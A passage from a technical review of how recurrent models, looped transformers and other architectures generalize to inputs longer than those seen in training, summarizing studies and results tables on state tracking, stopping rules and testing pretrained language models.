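where *I* leaves the state unchanged, *k* is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the token. If β is 0, nothing happens. If it is 1, the update erases the part of the state that lies along *k*. If it is 2, the update reverses that part, which is a reflection. Swapping two objects is a reflection too. With *k* = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the state (*a*, *b*, *c*) becomes (*b*, *a*, *c*). The usual version of DeltaNet keeps β below 1, so the change proposed by Grazzi and colleagues is what makes reflections possible.

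One reflection per token is enough for swaps, but moving five objects one place round a circle takes four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies several reflections per token, and the computing time grows in proportion. It trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. The models needed two reflections per token to work reliably on the longer sequences for S3, and four for S5.

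Tracking rearrangements of four objects took only two reflections per token, although counting swaps suggests three. This is because every rearrangement of four objects corresponds to a rotation of a cube, which rearranges its four long diagonals, and any rotation is the product of two reflections. Siems and colleagues found that one trained model worked this way, with values of β near 2 and three directions accounting for more than 95 per cent of the variation in its vectors *k*. Adding layers was less effective than adding reflections. With one reflection per token, the models needed three layers for S3, although the team proved that two can suffice, and even five layers failed on four objects.

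### Solutions that training does not reach

The S3 result for DeltaNet is one example of a wider gap. Shakerinava and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models on sequences that grew from 2 to 60 steps, then recorded the longest sequence, up to 1,000 steps, on which accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. None of the two-layer diagonal models could track three objects for even 100 steps, although the team had written down weights that do so for one of them, AUSSM. AUSSM's complex multipliers have magnitude exactly 1, so each number in its state can only rotate. A simple recurrent network with a nonlinear update reached 1,000 steps.

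The researchers then started AUSSM's training close to the weights they had worked out. The model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Its training can evidently converge to the right solution from nearby weights, but rarely does so from random ones.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose a cause of failure on longer inputs that would apply to many recurrent models. The state usually starts at zero during training, so a model trained on short sequences encounters only the states that occur soon after that start. Longer sequences produce states that the model did not encounter in training. In a Mamba-2 language model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

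This idea was tested by training existing Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, while varying the starting state.

| Starting state | Effect on texts longer than 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in the 780-million and 1.3-billion ones |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, but the largest still failed |
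| Final state from a different text | All three worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the preceding part of the same text | All three worked up to 32,000 tokens |

The last two options did about equally well, so the models needed training on realistic states but not on continuous long texts. With 500 extra training steps, models trained on 2,000-token texts worked on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

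This is strong evidence about language models, where the main measure was next-token prediction, but its implications for state tracking are less clear. The closest test was copying random strings. After training on lengths of 50 to 100, Mamba-2 got 27 per cent of characters right at length 300, and 47 per cent when its training had used final states from other sequences. A model that tracks parity exactly has only two states and reaches both within a few tokens, so it can reach an unfamiliar state only if its values drift away from those two.

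### Errors that the update cannot correct

In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) study drift. In the parity model whose state is 1 for even and −1 for odd, each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1. If an error moves the state from 1 to 1.1, the next two 1s take it to −1.1 and back to 1.1, so the error never shrinks. A multiplier of −0.9 would shrink the error, but it would also shrink the difference between even and odd.

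The argument extends to any linear update. Consider a sequence of inputs that returns every state to where it started, such as two ones in parity. Its combined effect is *h* → *Ah* + *b*, which leaves the correct value for each state, *c*, unchanged. Subtracting the equations for two states gives

*A*(*c* − *c*′) = *c* − *c*′

so *A* changes nothing along the direction that separates them. Any error in that direction stays as it is.

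A nonlinear update can shrink errors in the state. Suppose the update on a run of ones is *h* → tanh(−3*h*), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The state then alternates between about 0.995 and −0.995. If an error moves it to 0.8, the next two values are −0.984 and 0.9945, so the error has almost disappeared.

A linear model can still work for many steps if its errors are small. Suppose two states are 2 apart and each step adds an error of 0.002 in the same direction. The error is 0.12 after 60 steps and reaches 1, halfway to the other state, after 500. Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest test sequence on which accuracy was at least 90 per cent, first for one-layer models and then for two-layer models. A dash means that the model did not learn the task at the training lengths.

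| Model | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Full matrix with a gate set by the token | Linear | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
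| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Parity is a weak test of error correction, because an error only changes sign with each flip, and the answer stays right while the error is small. The other two tasks separate the models better. For linear models trained on S3, how long a model stayed accurate could be predicted well from the step at which the spread of values within each state first reached half the distance between states (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales).

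Only some nonlinear updates correct errors. Rescaling the whole state to a fixed norm failed on S3, while models that applied tanh or one of several other functions to individual numbers or pairs of numbers in the state reached 1,000 steps.

The figures are the best over several settings and three seeds, and those in the middle of the range are unreliable. One-layer AUSSM lasted 940 steps on addition modulo 6 in the study by Shakerinava and colleagues but 200 in this one, with the same training length. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which errors build up. The Gated DeltaNets trained on StateBench had perfect accuracy on sequences of 64,000 assignments at the increment level, although those sequences also contain some overwrites, which erase earlier errors.

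### Removing the added term

In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) identified the term *b* as the source of the error that training leaves in the update for one family of models. Each model had a single layer that applied a fixed number of exact reflections per token and then added *b*. Reflections preserve the length of the state, so only *b* could change it. Howe trained two otherwise identical versions, one with *b* and one without, on 4,000 sequences of 32 steps with a label at every step.

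In each task, the model tracked the position of one object through a sequence of moves, each of which was one of two kinds. The table shows median accuracy over five seeds at step 512, 16 times the training length. Every version listed had perfect accuracy at step 32. The last column shows how many models trained with *b* had more than 90 per cent accuracy at step 512 after Howe set *b* to zero without further training.

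| Task | Reflections per token | With *b* | Without *b* | Accurate after setting *b* to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 50% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Four objects | 3 | 26% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 4 | 22% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, all rearrangements (S5) | 4 | 20% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 2 of 5 |

The scores with *b* are about what guessing would give. On the first four tasks, deleting one term turned complete failure into exact tracking.

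The last column shows that setting *b* to zero did not ruin accuracy at step 32 in any of the 49 runs that had learned their task. Howe had predicted before the main runs that it would, expecting the models to rely on *b* to fit the training data. On the first four tasks, most of the models with the fewest reflections needed to fit the task had learned the general rule, but *b* had masked this in their results.

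In another experiment, Howe started training from exact solutions built by hand, with *b* at zero. Before training, accuracy at step 512 was 100 per cent. Ordinary training then made *b* grow, and accuracy fell to 50 per cent on parity and 23 per cent on S5. Without *b*, the same training left the solution intact. Howe suggests that the loss keeps rewarding more confident answers even when all the answers are right. A longer state gives more confident answers, but reflections can't lengthen the state, so training does it through *b*. This adds a drift that is harmless over 32 steps but not over 512. This is probably not the whole explanation, because larger weights in the output layer should also raise confidence.

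### Limits of the result

Counting modulo 3 did not fit the pattern. Even without *b*, median accuracy at step 512 with two reflections per token was no better than guessing, and with four it was zero, although individual runs were perfect. A third of a turn depends on the learned angle between two reflections, and small errors in that angle can accumulate. A turn that is off by 0.12 degrees per step, always in the same direction, is off by 61 degrees after 512 steps, just past the midpoint between two of the three states. This can't be the full reason, because the moves in S5 also depend on learned angles. Howe does not explain the difference.

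Setting *b* to zero also worked less well when the model had more reflections than it needed. On parity with two or four reflections per token, it restored accuracy in only one or two of five seeds. With too few reflections, neither version could learn the task even at the training length. Four objects needed three reflections here but only two in DeltaProduct, probably because the models had to give different kinds of answer. DeltaProduct's models output the whole rearrangement, while Howe's had to read off one object's position with a linear function. A cube's diagonal looks the same when it is turned end to end, so its position in space has no definite sign that a linear function could use.

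The experiments used only one optimiser and, apart from some reference runs, one family of models. Howe recorded the predictions in a personal code repository, not with an independent registry. Howe acknowledges that other models can track S5 far beyond their training length with an added term. The study by Shakerinava and colleagues offers a rough check, because it includes a simplified AUSSM without *b* and one other component. On the six tasks where order doesn't matter, the simplified version handled longer inputs than the full one on all six with two layers, but on only two with one layer.

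### What this implies for the other explanations

Howe argues that unvisited states can't be the cause in these models, since accuracy fell even when training started from an exact solution and short sequences already covered its states. This shows that the decline can begin without a gap in coverage. But once *b* has grown, long sequences push the state to values that never occurred in training. Varying the starting state might have penalised that drift, but Howe did not try it.

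The error-correction theory is easier to reconcile with the result. A model without *b* still has a linear update and can't correct errors, yet it was accurate for 512 steps. How long a linear model stays accurate therefore depends heavily on how much error each step has after training. The theory still predicts failure at some greater length if any error remains.

The two experiments that started near a solution are harder to reconcile. Howe cites Shakerinava and colleagues as showing that the failure persists even when training starts there, but they reported the opposite for AUSSM on S3. The models and tasks differ, so both results may be right, and whether training preserves a correct solution may depend on the architecture.

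Setting *b* to zero and repeating the long test is an easy way to check a model of this kind for a hidden general rule. This check is not suitable for language models, because the added term carries the content of the text into the state.

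## Looped transformers and models with an external memory

A recurrent model does more work on longer inputs because it updates its state once per token. A looped transformer does more work by applying the same few layers to the whole input repeatedly. If *E* holds the vectors for the input tokens and *H*ₜ the values at every position after pass *t*, a common design computes

*H*ₜ = *F*(*H*ₜ₋₁ + *E*)

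where *F* is the same block of layers at every pass. Twenty passes through a three-layer block give the depth of a 60-layer transformer with about a twentieth of its weights, and the same block can run for 40 passes on a longer input.

Adding *E* at every pass keeps the input available. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that without this repeated addition, the states a loop can settle into cannot depend strongly on the input.

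### Learning one pass from final answers

RASP-L, the language of short transformer programs, has no loops, and no one knows of a short program in it for parity or ordinary addition. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) put the loop outside the program. They consider tasks that can be solved by running one RASP-L program *T*(*n*) times on an input of length *n*. For parity, *T*(*n*) = *n*. Each pass shifts the bits one place to the right and flips the answer if the arriving bit is 1. On 01101, the bits arrive in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, so the answer starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where the final 1 means odd.

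The training data contained each input, its final answer and the number of passes, but no intermediate results. The model had to produce the answer for a 9-bit string after 9 passes and for a 10-bit string after 10, which encourages the block to learn a step that works for any number of passes. The models used no position encoding and output the whole answer at once.

After training on lengths below 20, looped transformers with a variable number of passes were nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits. They were also nearly perfect on binary addition and copying with inputs ten places longer than those in training, where ordinary transformers failed. A version that always ran 20 passes did better than an ordinary transformer on some tasks but worse than the models with a variable number of passes, so reusing the layers explains only part of the gain.

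### When to stop

Someone who knows *T*(*n*) can set the number of passes directly. Fan and colleagues also tried running extra passes and choosing the one where the model was most confident in its answer. This worked well when they chose one pass for all test inputs of a given length. Choosing separately for each input worked almost as well on addition and copying, where the answer stopped changing once it was correct, but less well on tasks where it kept changing.

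A model can also learn when to stop. *LT2* (2026) describes an older method in which the model computes a number between 0 and 1 after each pass and stops once the sum reaches 0.99. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it stops after the third pass. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) examines another method, in which the model computes the probability of stopping now, given that it is still running. Training in this method also favours early stopping, with a target distribution that averages about three passes out of eight.

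A learned stopping rule can fail on longer problems. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained models to determine whether a path joins two points in a network. With the running-total stopping rule, the number of passes barely grew on longer paths, and accuracy fell to chance for paths of 8 or more links. Chen's design instead draws the number of passes at random during training and lets the user set it afterwards.

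Training can score only the last pass, score several passes, or compare each pass with a known intermediate result. Scoring every pass made Chen's wider models worse on longer paths, possibly because information could travel only one link per pass, so a model scored too early could do little more than guess.

The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers reporting results that if training used up to 20 passes, a test with 20 passes doesn't show whether the block still works at 40, even if the test problems are longer than those in training.

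### Random stopping

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* uses a design like that of Fan and colleagues to compare four ways of setting the number of passes in training. In the learned version, part of the model assigns a probability to each stopping point. Training samples one, measures the error there, and makes stopping points with low error more likely.

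The researchers trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60, with 32 seeds for addition and 18 for each other task. The first figure in the table is the average percentage of correct answers when the best pass for each input is chosen using the known answer. The second is the percentage with the method's own stopping rule.

| Passes in training | Binary addition | Brackets of one type | Listing each symbol once | Copying |
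|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 / 17.8 | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.1 / 24.4 | 62.3 / 33.0 |
| Equal to the length | 22.1 / 14.3 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 68.7 / 43.8 |
| Within 5 of the length, at random | 30.9 / 29.6 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 |
| Learned random stopping | 45.0 / 39.2 | 97.5 / 93.2 | 82.8 / 77.5 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

Fan and colleagues also set the number of passes equal to the length. Here, average accuracy on addition with this schedule reached 90 per cent only up to 20 digits, although the best runs went much further. Fan and colleagues' nearly perfect results at about 30 digits may therefore not be typical of a new run.

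Both random schedules brought the two figures closer together, because they train the model to answer correctly at several neighbouring passes. Learned stopping also cut the standard deviation between seeds on addition from 9.9 points to 2.7. On copying it made the runs just as consistent but less accurate, so consistency between seeds is not evidence that the models have learned the general rule.

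The learned rule was limited to 30 passes in the tests, but the model solved 93.2 per cent of the bracket problems at lengths up to 60. It therefore can't have used one pass per symbol on the longest problems.

### Why the loop breaks down on very long inputs

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked for the cause inside trained models. One task was to follow a chain of relations, for example from a person to her employer, the employer's city and then the city's mayor. Training chains had at most 11 steps. The researchers studied the design of Fan and colleagues and a design from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) that receives the input only once and draws the number of passes independently of length.

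The two designs learned different procedures. In the first, the answer position held the current entity, and each pass selected the next relation to apply to it. In the second, the position of each relation came to hold the entity reached at that point, and the results spread along the input. Both procedures kept working for some steps beyond 11.

On inputs of 30 tokens, however, the first model got only 5.5 per cent of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the state at its answer position with the state from the same pass of a run on only the first 20 tokens, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6 per cent. They had left the relations unchanged, so the state itself must have deteriorated.

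In the second model, extra passes preserved an early entity in the state but changed its form, so the next step could no longer use it. After several extra passes, a simple readout still recovered the entity with 96.9 per cent accuracy, but the model's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the state raised that score to 0.698.

The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. If *h*ₖ is the probability of an error at step *k* when all earlier steps were right, the probability of completing *K* steps without an error is

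(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ), with the last factor at *k* = *K*

If *h* is constant, accuracy follows the *p*ⁿ curve of a sound but noisy procedure. Here the states deteriorate, so *h* grows and accuracy falls faster than *p*ⁿ.

Liang and colleagues also found that models can give right answers on long inputs without following the intended steps. In one task, each step multiplies the current value by the next input number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. When the divisor is 50, two tens in a row give 11 whatever came before, so a model can ignore much of a long input. The first design generalised for every composite divisor tested. Prime divisors don't allow such shortcuts, and it generalised for only one of the three tested. A long test is therefore more informative if early inputs still affect the answer.

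### How the input presents each step

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (November 2026), Jung, Jung and colleagues trained looped models to track five objects through 2 to 10 swaps. They wrote each swap as a single token or as a sentence of several tokens. The table gives the percentage of fully correct final arrangements for a one-layer block, averaged over three seeds.

| Each swap written as | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
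|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One token | Sine-wave absolute | 100 | 18.0 | 0 |
| A sentence | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sentence | Sine-wave absolute | 100 | 0.3 | 0 |

A four-layer block, twice as wide, raised the best result to 99.4 per cent at 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1 per cent at 20 to 40. An ordinary 12-layer transformer of the same width scored 38.1 per cent and zero on the same ranges. Every model was close to chance at 40 to 80 swaps. The single-token format also makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to identify which words describe a swap and which objects it involves.

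### Evaluating a bracketed expression

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds much more of the procedure into the model's loop. Each pass counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts of an expression, evaluates those parts, and leaves the rest unchanged. For ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the first pass evaluates both inner brackets to give (1 and 1), and the second gives 1. The model stops when no brackets remain, so the number of passes always equals the depth of nesting.

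Ito and colleagues trained three versions of the model on expressions one or two levels deep. The version for true-or-false expressions has 280 parameters, and two larger versions handle arithmetic modulo 10 and lists of operations such as "maximum". For each task, at least nine of ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded, and the resulting models made no errors on expressions 3 to 30 levels deep and up to 41,389 tokens long. Intermediate results are whole symbols, so small errors do not build up from pass to pass.

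A standard looped transformer was trained on the same expressions and given the number of passes to run. On true-or-false expressions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent at depth 2 to between 50 and 61 per cent at depth 3. Its accuracy also collapsed on the other two tasks, but only one run in five for each position encoding had learned the training depths there. The comparison puts the standard model at a disadvantage, because training on only two depths gives it little variety in the number of passes. It still shows that repeating a block, even with brackets in the input, is not enough for a model to generalise to deeper expressions.

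### Multiplication on a grid

A neural cellular automaton updates every cell of a grid with the same small network, whose input is only the cell and its immediate neighbours. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* uses one to multiply two binary numbers. The cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product of bit *i* of one number and bit *j* of the other. At each step these products move diagonally towards the first column, where cells pass carries down to the next row.

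For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column, from the lowest bit, goes through

1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

and the last column is 9 in binary. Each 2 becomes a 0 and sends a 1 to the next row.

After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors on random pairs of up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest training length. Random pairs are normally weak evidence that a model can handle long carries, as the Neural GPU showed, but here the procedure itself gives a better reason for confidence. A cell in the first column keeps at most 1, receives a carry of at most 1 and receives a product of at most 1, so it never holds more than 3. Longer numbers need more steps but don't produce larger cell values.

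The researchers ran the correct rule to produce intermediate grids and trained the network to predict the next one, so the network did not have to find this procedure on its own. They also gave it a signal for whether each cell's value was odd or even, and rounded every cell to a whole number after each step. Transformers and Mamba also learned to predict a single step perfectly on these grids but failed when they had to repeat the step on larger grids.

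### Learning from a program's actions

*Differentiable Exact Learning* trains a small controller that moves around an unlimited grid. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its state update is linear, without the added term that caused drift in Howe's experiments. The training data record everything a hand-written program read, wrote and did on short problems, but not its internal states. Binary addition took 25 such records, and decimal multiplication took 10,000.

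The successful decimal models added two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines, which takes about 50 million correct actions in a row. Ordinary recurrent networks also reached the test limits on binary addition and multiplication, so the results do not depend on this update.

More than one program fits the short records. For binary addition, the researchers constructed a wrong program that matches every record for numbers of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, compared with 11 for the right program. Trained models with room for such wrong programs still reached the test limit in five of six settings for addition and five of six for multiplication. Training evidently favoured the general rule, but the paper does not establish why.

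No general method can compute how long the test inputs must be to show that a controller of this kind works at every length. The researchers therefore extracted explicit programs from trained models, either by grouping similar internal states or by sharpening the models' probabilities, and proved that these programs add and multiply correctly at every length. The proof extends to the trained networks only if their internal values stay close enough to the extracted states, a condition the researchers tested in experiments but did not prove.

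### A memory with hidden positions

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trace failures on long inputs to quantities that take new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count. A model can compute parity with a table that depends on such a quantity, or with a running bit, which does not. Like the bit, a comparison of whether two things match has only two possible values at any input length, so He and Wu designed a memory whose controller can use matches but not positions.

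The memory has three clocks. Each consists of rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 places that advance together, so a setting recurs only after 2,310 steps. The controller can move a clock, reset it, or retrieve what was stored when the clock last had a matching setting, but the controller never receives the setting. To reverse ABC, it moves a clock forward as it stores each letter, then moves the clock back and retrieves C, B and A.

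He and Wu trained the controller on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, using only inputs and answers of lengths 1 to 40, and tested it at lengths 41 to 500. Of the 30 runs that fitted the training lengths, 27 averaged at least 99 per cent on the longer inputs. Only 12 of the 19 LSTM runs that fitted the training lengths did so, all on tasks that need no growing memory, and none of the 19 such transformer runs did. The machine solved nine tasks, including string reversal, copying and binary addition. No run learned multiplication, square roots, sorting five kinds of symbol, or two tasks with bracketed arithmetic.

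Larger rings extend the memory without retraining. After training on strings of at most five symbols, the reversal models reversed a million symbols without error. When He and Wu let the memory blend nearby settings instead of requiring an exact match, the models still fitted short inputs, but accuracy at length 500 fell to 48–71 per cent on the tasks that use the memory.

One experiment used short inputs to test whether a model depends on position. Some controllers received the step number as an extra input, which was then shifted on short examples to values from long ones. On an arithmetic task, the shift changed 33 to 55 per cent of the answers, and those models scored only 29 to 67 per cent at length 500. The shift did not change the answers of models trained on string reversal, which stayed exact.

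### What the designers supplied

These models differ in how much of the solution their designers had to know before training.

| Model | Supplied in advance | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer of Fan and colleagues | The number of passes for each length | Final answers |
| Looped transformer with learned stopping | A maximum number of passes | Final answers |
| Bracket-evaluating transformer | Fully bracketed input, and the rule that the deepest brackets come first | Final answers |
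| Neural cellular automaton | A two-dimensional layout, an odd-or-even signal and rounding | The correct grid after every step |
| Grid controller | A grid to work on, and usually the number of states | Every action of a working program |
| Memory with clocks | Three clocks and exact matching | Final answers |

The cellular automaton and the grid controller do exact arithmetic on the longest inputs, but both require a program that already solves the task, and that program could be run instead. Their training methods are more useful for tasks where people can record a skilled worker's actions but cannot write down the rule behind them. The bracket-evaluating model needs no intermediate results, but its input must already show which operations to do first. Ito and colleagues say it does not directly handle long addition, where carries pass from one digit to the next.

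The number of passes may be hard to supply if the algorithm is unknown. Parity takes *n* passes if the model processes one bit at a time, but far fewer if it combines bits in pairs. Models that learn when to stop avoid this choice, up to a set maximum number of passes, but have so far generalized only to much smaller multiples of their training length.

The memory with clocks assumes the least about the particular task, but three clocks are too few for some tasks. On those tasks, it failed to fit even the training data, which a user would notice at once. Training on inputs that are too short is harder to detect. Binary addition needs training inputs of at least nine symbols to cover every situation that can arise in its procedure, and other tasks have their own minimum. In a set of 72 runs on short inputs, all fitted their training data, but none of the 21 trained below the minimum worked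 on longer inputs. Nobody can calculate that minimum without the algorithm, so checking the model still requires some longer problems with known answers.

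## Judging large pretrained language models

Someone who trains a model on 20-bit strings knows its training length, but that number is usually unavailable for a general language model. A developer may publish the size of the input window, but a tester can't tell from a 64,000-token window whether the training text contained any 30-digit products or lists of 500 swaps. Without a training length, the tester can't calculate a length factor and can only measure how accuracy changes as problems grow.

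General models also have more ways to reach an answer. They can answer immediately, write out their reasoning, or use a calculator or a program. If a model finds the parity of 10,000 bits by running a short script, the answer is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model itself can compute parity at that length.

### Setting up the test

Giving the model the same problems under three conditions separates these cases.

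| Condition | What the model may do | What a failure on long inputs may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the final answer, with reasoning switched off | The model cannot compute the rule at that length in a single pass |
| Written reasoning | Write any amount of text first, without tools | A step went wrong, the model lost its place, or it ran out of tokens |
| Tools | Run code or use a calculator | The model wrote the wrong program, copied the input wrongly or did not use the tool |

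1. Generate new problems at lengths from well below to well above what the job needs. Include rare cases, such as long carries and repeated digits.
2. Write each problem in several formats with the same underlying steps, and report a score for each format.
3. Vary the number of steps and the number of tokens separately. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that carry out long tasks, points out that the two can change independently. Software that keeps summarising a model's progress, for example, can fit a task with many steps into a short input window.
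4. Record the reasoning setting, the token limit and the available tools. Count answers that hit the limit separately from wrong answers.
5. When tools are available, check which program the model ran and what input it gave the program.

### The same problem in six formats

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows why the format matters. Its benchmark, StateBench, covers four levels of state tracking and presents each problem in six formats: computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and numbers hidden in an essay, as in the RULER tests. In the version with people, copying one variable to another becomes "Taylor moves to Bob's current location".

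The researchers tested Olmo 3 and a hybrid version with recurrent layers, both open models with 7 billion parameters, along with several smaller models. None had any further training on the benchmark. The models had first trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and later on texts of up to 64,000. The test inputs were up to 128,000 tokens long.

Most models did well on the set-once problems, but the smallest transformer, with 275 million parameters, fell to chance beyond the 8,000-token training range. On overwrite problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 per cent, and all the models got worse on longer inputs. On swap problems, every model was at chance at every length.

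These are the best scores across the six formats, so a user with a different format should expect lower ones. Small models were nearly perfect on set-once problems in the RULER format but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. The larger models also handled longer inputs better in the RULER format. Someone who tested a small model in only one of these formats could have concluded that it had learned the task or that it had learned nothing, depending on the format.

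### Direct answers

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa and colleagues gave five language models many of the tasks they had used to test small transformers. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with written reasoning switched off. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of size 12. The problems ranged in size from 8 to 128, and a task counted as solved if at least one model reached a chance-corrected score of 90 per cent at size 128.

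The models solved only tasks that require finding a single item, such as checking whether a string contains a zero or whether a list of connections includes a particular connection. On short inputs, they had some success at deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros and at reporting the symbol at a given position, but they failed as the inputs grew.

Small transformers had learned both of those last two tasks when trained on them. They could not learn the connection task from final answers alone, though the language models solved it. General models therefore do not simply repeat the failures of small transformers on a larger scale. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods and how text is split into tokens all contribute.

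In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked at the wrong answers small open models give when they multiply directly. The prompts contained only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens. The best-studied model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56 per cent of 16,991 problems right. Its wrong answers differed from the correct ones by only 1.1 per cent on average, so a score that accepted approximate answers would hide many of the errors.

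When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent expected for random wrong digits. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the two highest places, most errors were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

The model evidently had partial information about the tens digit even when it could not identify the digit exactly. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, possibly because their accuracy was too low. An error pattern found in one model therefore does not reliably show what another model has learned.

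### Transformer limits after pretraining

Large language models train on far more varied text than small transformers trained on a single task, and this variety might remove the limits found in the small ones. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copying and retrieval. In one retrieval task, the model receives a string such as k 4 b 7 k 9 and must report the symbol after the first k, which is 4, or after the last k, which is 9. The first-k version has a program in the extended form of C-RASP, so theory predicts that transformers can solve it on inputs longer than those they trained on. The last-k version, which resembles the flip-flop task, has no such program. Copying has one only if no symbol repeats.

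The team first tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 symbols, with worked examples in the prompt. The results did not follow the theory. Copying strings with repeated symbols was almost perfect, while finding the symbol after the first k was difficult. The models were also consistently better at reporting the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, although the theory treats the two directions alike.

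The difference between directions came from pretraining. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, which is useful for predicting ordinary text. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled these heads, forward copying became much worse but backward copying hardly changed. Disabling the heads that copy the preceding token had the opposite effect.

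They then fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The difference between directions largely disappeared. The model was perfect on every task with a program in the extended form of C-RASP, and its accuracy fell on every task without one. This is good evidence that pretraining on text does not by itself remove the limits. But the evidence comes from one older model, and the team counted only runs where training error fell to zero.

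The limit also appeared in a more ordinary task, when the team asked larger models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text. Copying errors nearly always began at a token that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph. An induction head can't tell which successor is right from the current token alone. The team analysed only outputs of roughly the right length, so the result doesn't show how often copying errors occur.

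### A shortcut that training on images reduced

Further training can replace a shortcut even when the new examples aren't longer than the old ones. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on a retrieval task with up to eight objects. A typical problem lists a red circle and a green triangle, then labels the circle as item A and the triangle as item B. The model has to identify which item is red.

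The model learned to match positions in the list rather than link red to the circle and the circle to item A. It located red in the first pair, located the circle in the first pair too, and chose the item assigned to the circle, without recording that the circle was red. This worked perfectly for eight objects, but accuracy averaged only 37.2 per cent on longer lists.

The researchers then replaced the written descriptions with pictures in which the objects could appear anywhere, so position was no longer a useful clue. After a final training stage that mixed pictures with text, accuracy on longer text-only lists rose to 69.5 per cent, although the model had still never been trained on more than eight objects. Copying internal values between pairs of inputs showed that the model now relied mainly on content.

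Each picture takes up many tokens, so the model might have improved only because it had trained on more positions. To test this, the researchers inserted tokens that the model could not attend to between the text descriptions. This raised the text-only model's score to 57.5 per cent, less than the pictures did. Using both pictures and inserted tokens gave 83.6 per cent.

Released models show a similar difference. Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, scored 76.0 per cent on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6 per cent for the text model it was built from. In three generations of Qwen, the image versions also relied more on content than the text versions did. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because released models can differ in other parts of their training. In practice, it helps to look for data that make the shortcut fail, whether or not they contain images.

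### What written reasoning adds

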